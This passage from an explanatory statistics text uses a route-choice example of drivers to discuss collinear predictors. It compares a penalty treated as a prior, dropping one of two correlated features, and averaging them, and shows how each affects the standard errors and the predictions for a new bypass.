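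But the estimate along the flat direction comes almost entirely from the penalty. The penalty is equivalent to a prior belief that each weight is probably close to zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√(100 × 0.1) = 0.32. After 100 trips, the standard deviation along the flat direction is 0.29, so the trips have added almost no information about it. If the drivers' true weights are 1 and 0, the penalised fit predicts that 54% of them will take the bypass, when 73% will. A penalty is reasonable if we hold that prior belief, or if we only need predictions on the old roads, but its curvature should not go into a standard error as though it came from data. Villin and colleagues also add a small constant to the accumulated matrix when they skip the warm-up, but only to make the gains computable, and it does not enter the estimate of the weights.

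The other treatment is to drop one of the collinear features. An analyst who drops time gets a distance weight of 1.0 with a standard error of 0.15, and one who drops distance gets a time weight of 1.0 with the same standard error. Both models fit the old trips well, and both weights look precisely measured, but the first analyst predicts 73% for the bypass and the second 27%. The standard errors don't include the uncertainty about which feature to drop. In Feng and colleagues' tests, excluding highly correlated climate variables made no significant difference to Maxent's accuracy, even when they applied the model to a new region.

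Merging distance and time into their average avoids the arbitrary choice. The old trips determine the single remaining weight well, and it measures how strongly a route being both longer and slower affects drivers' choices. However, the merged feature has the same value for the bypass as for the existing connection. The model therefore predicts an even split whatever the drivers' tastes are, because it can no longer represent a trade-off between distance and time.
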